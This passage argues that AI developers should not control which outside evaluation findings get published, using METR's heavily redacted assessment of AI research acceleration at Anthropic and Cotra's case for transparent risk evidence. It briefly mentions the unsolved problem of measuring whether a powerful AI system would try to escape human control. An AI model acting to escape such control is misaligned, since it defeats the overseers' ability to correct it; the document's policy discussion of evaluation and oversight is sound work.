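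The developers' arguments about knowledge and speed justify extensive internal testing and are also reasons to let outsiders see more of it, but they do not justify letting the company choose which findings to publish. Security justifies some redactions, such as details that would help someone steal a model. It is a weaker reason to ban all publication of results about internal models, because a report can often describe a failure without explaining how to build the system that failed.

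METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that a developer with broad redaction rights can keep important evidence from readers even when the evaluator has unusually good access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

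But they cannot check the reasoning, and METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to rely on private judgments. Accountants can audit a company because they have established methods and standard claims to test. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and researchers cannot use hidden evidence to develop one.

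A second evaluator with access to the same material could test METR's interpretation without making the secrets public. That check would be independent of Anthropic only if someone else chose the evaluator, and at present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.
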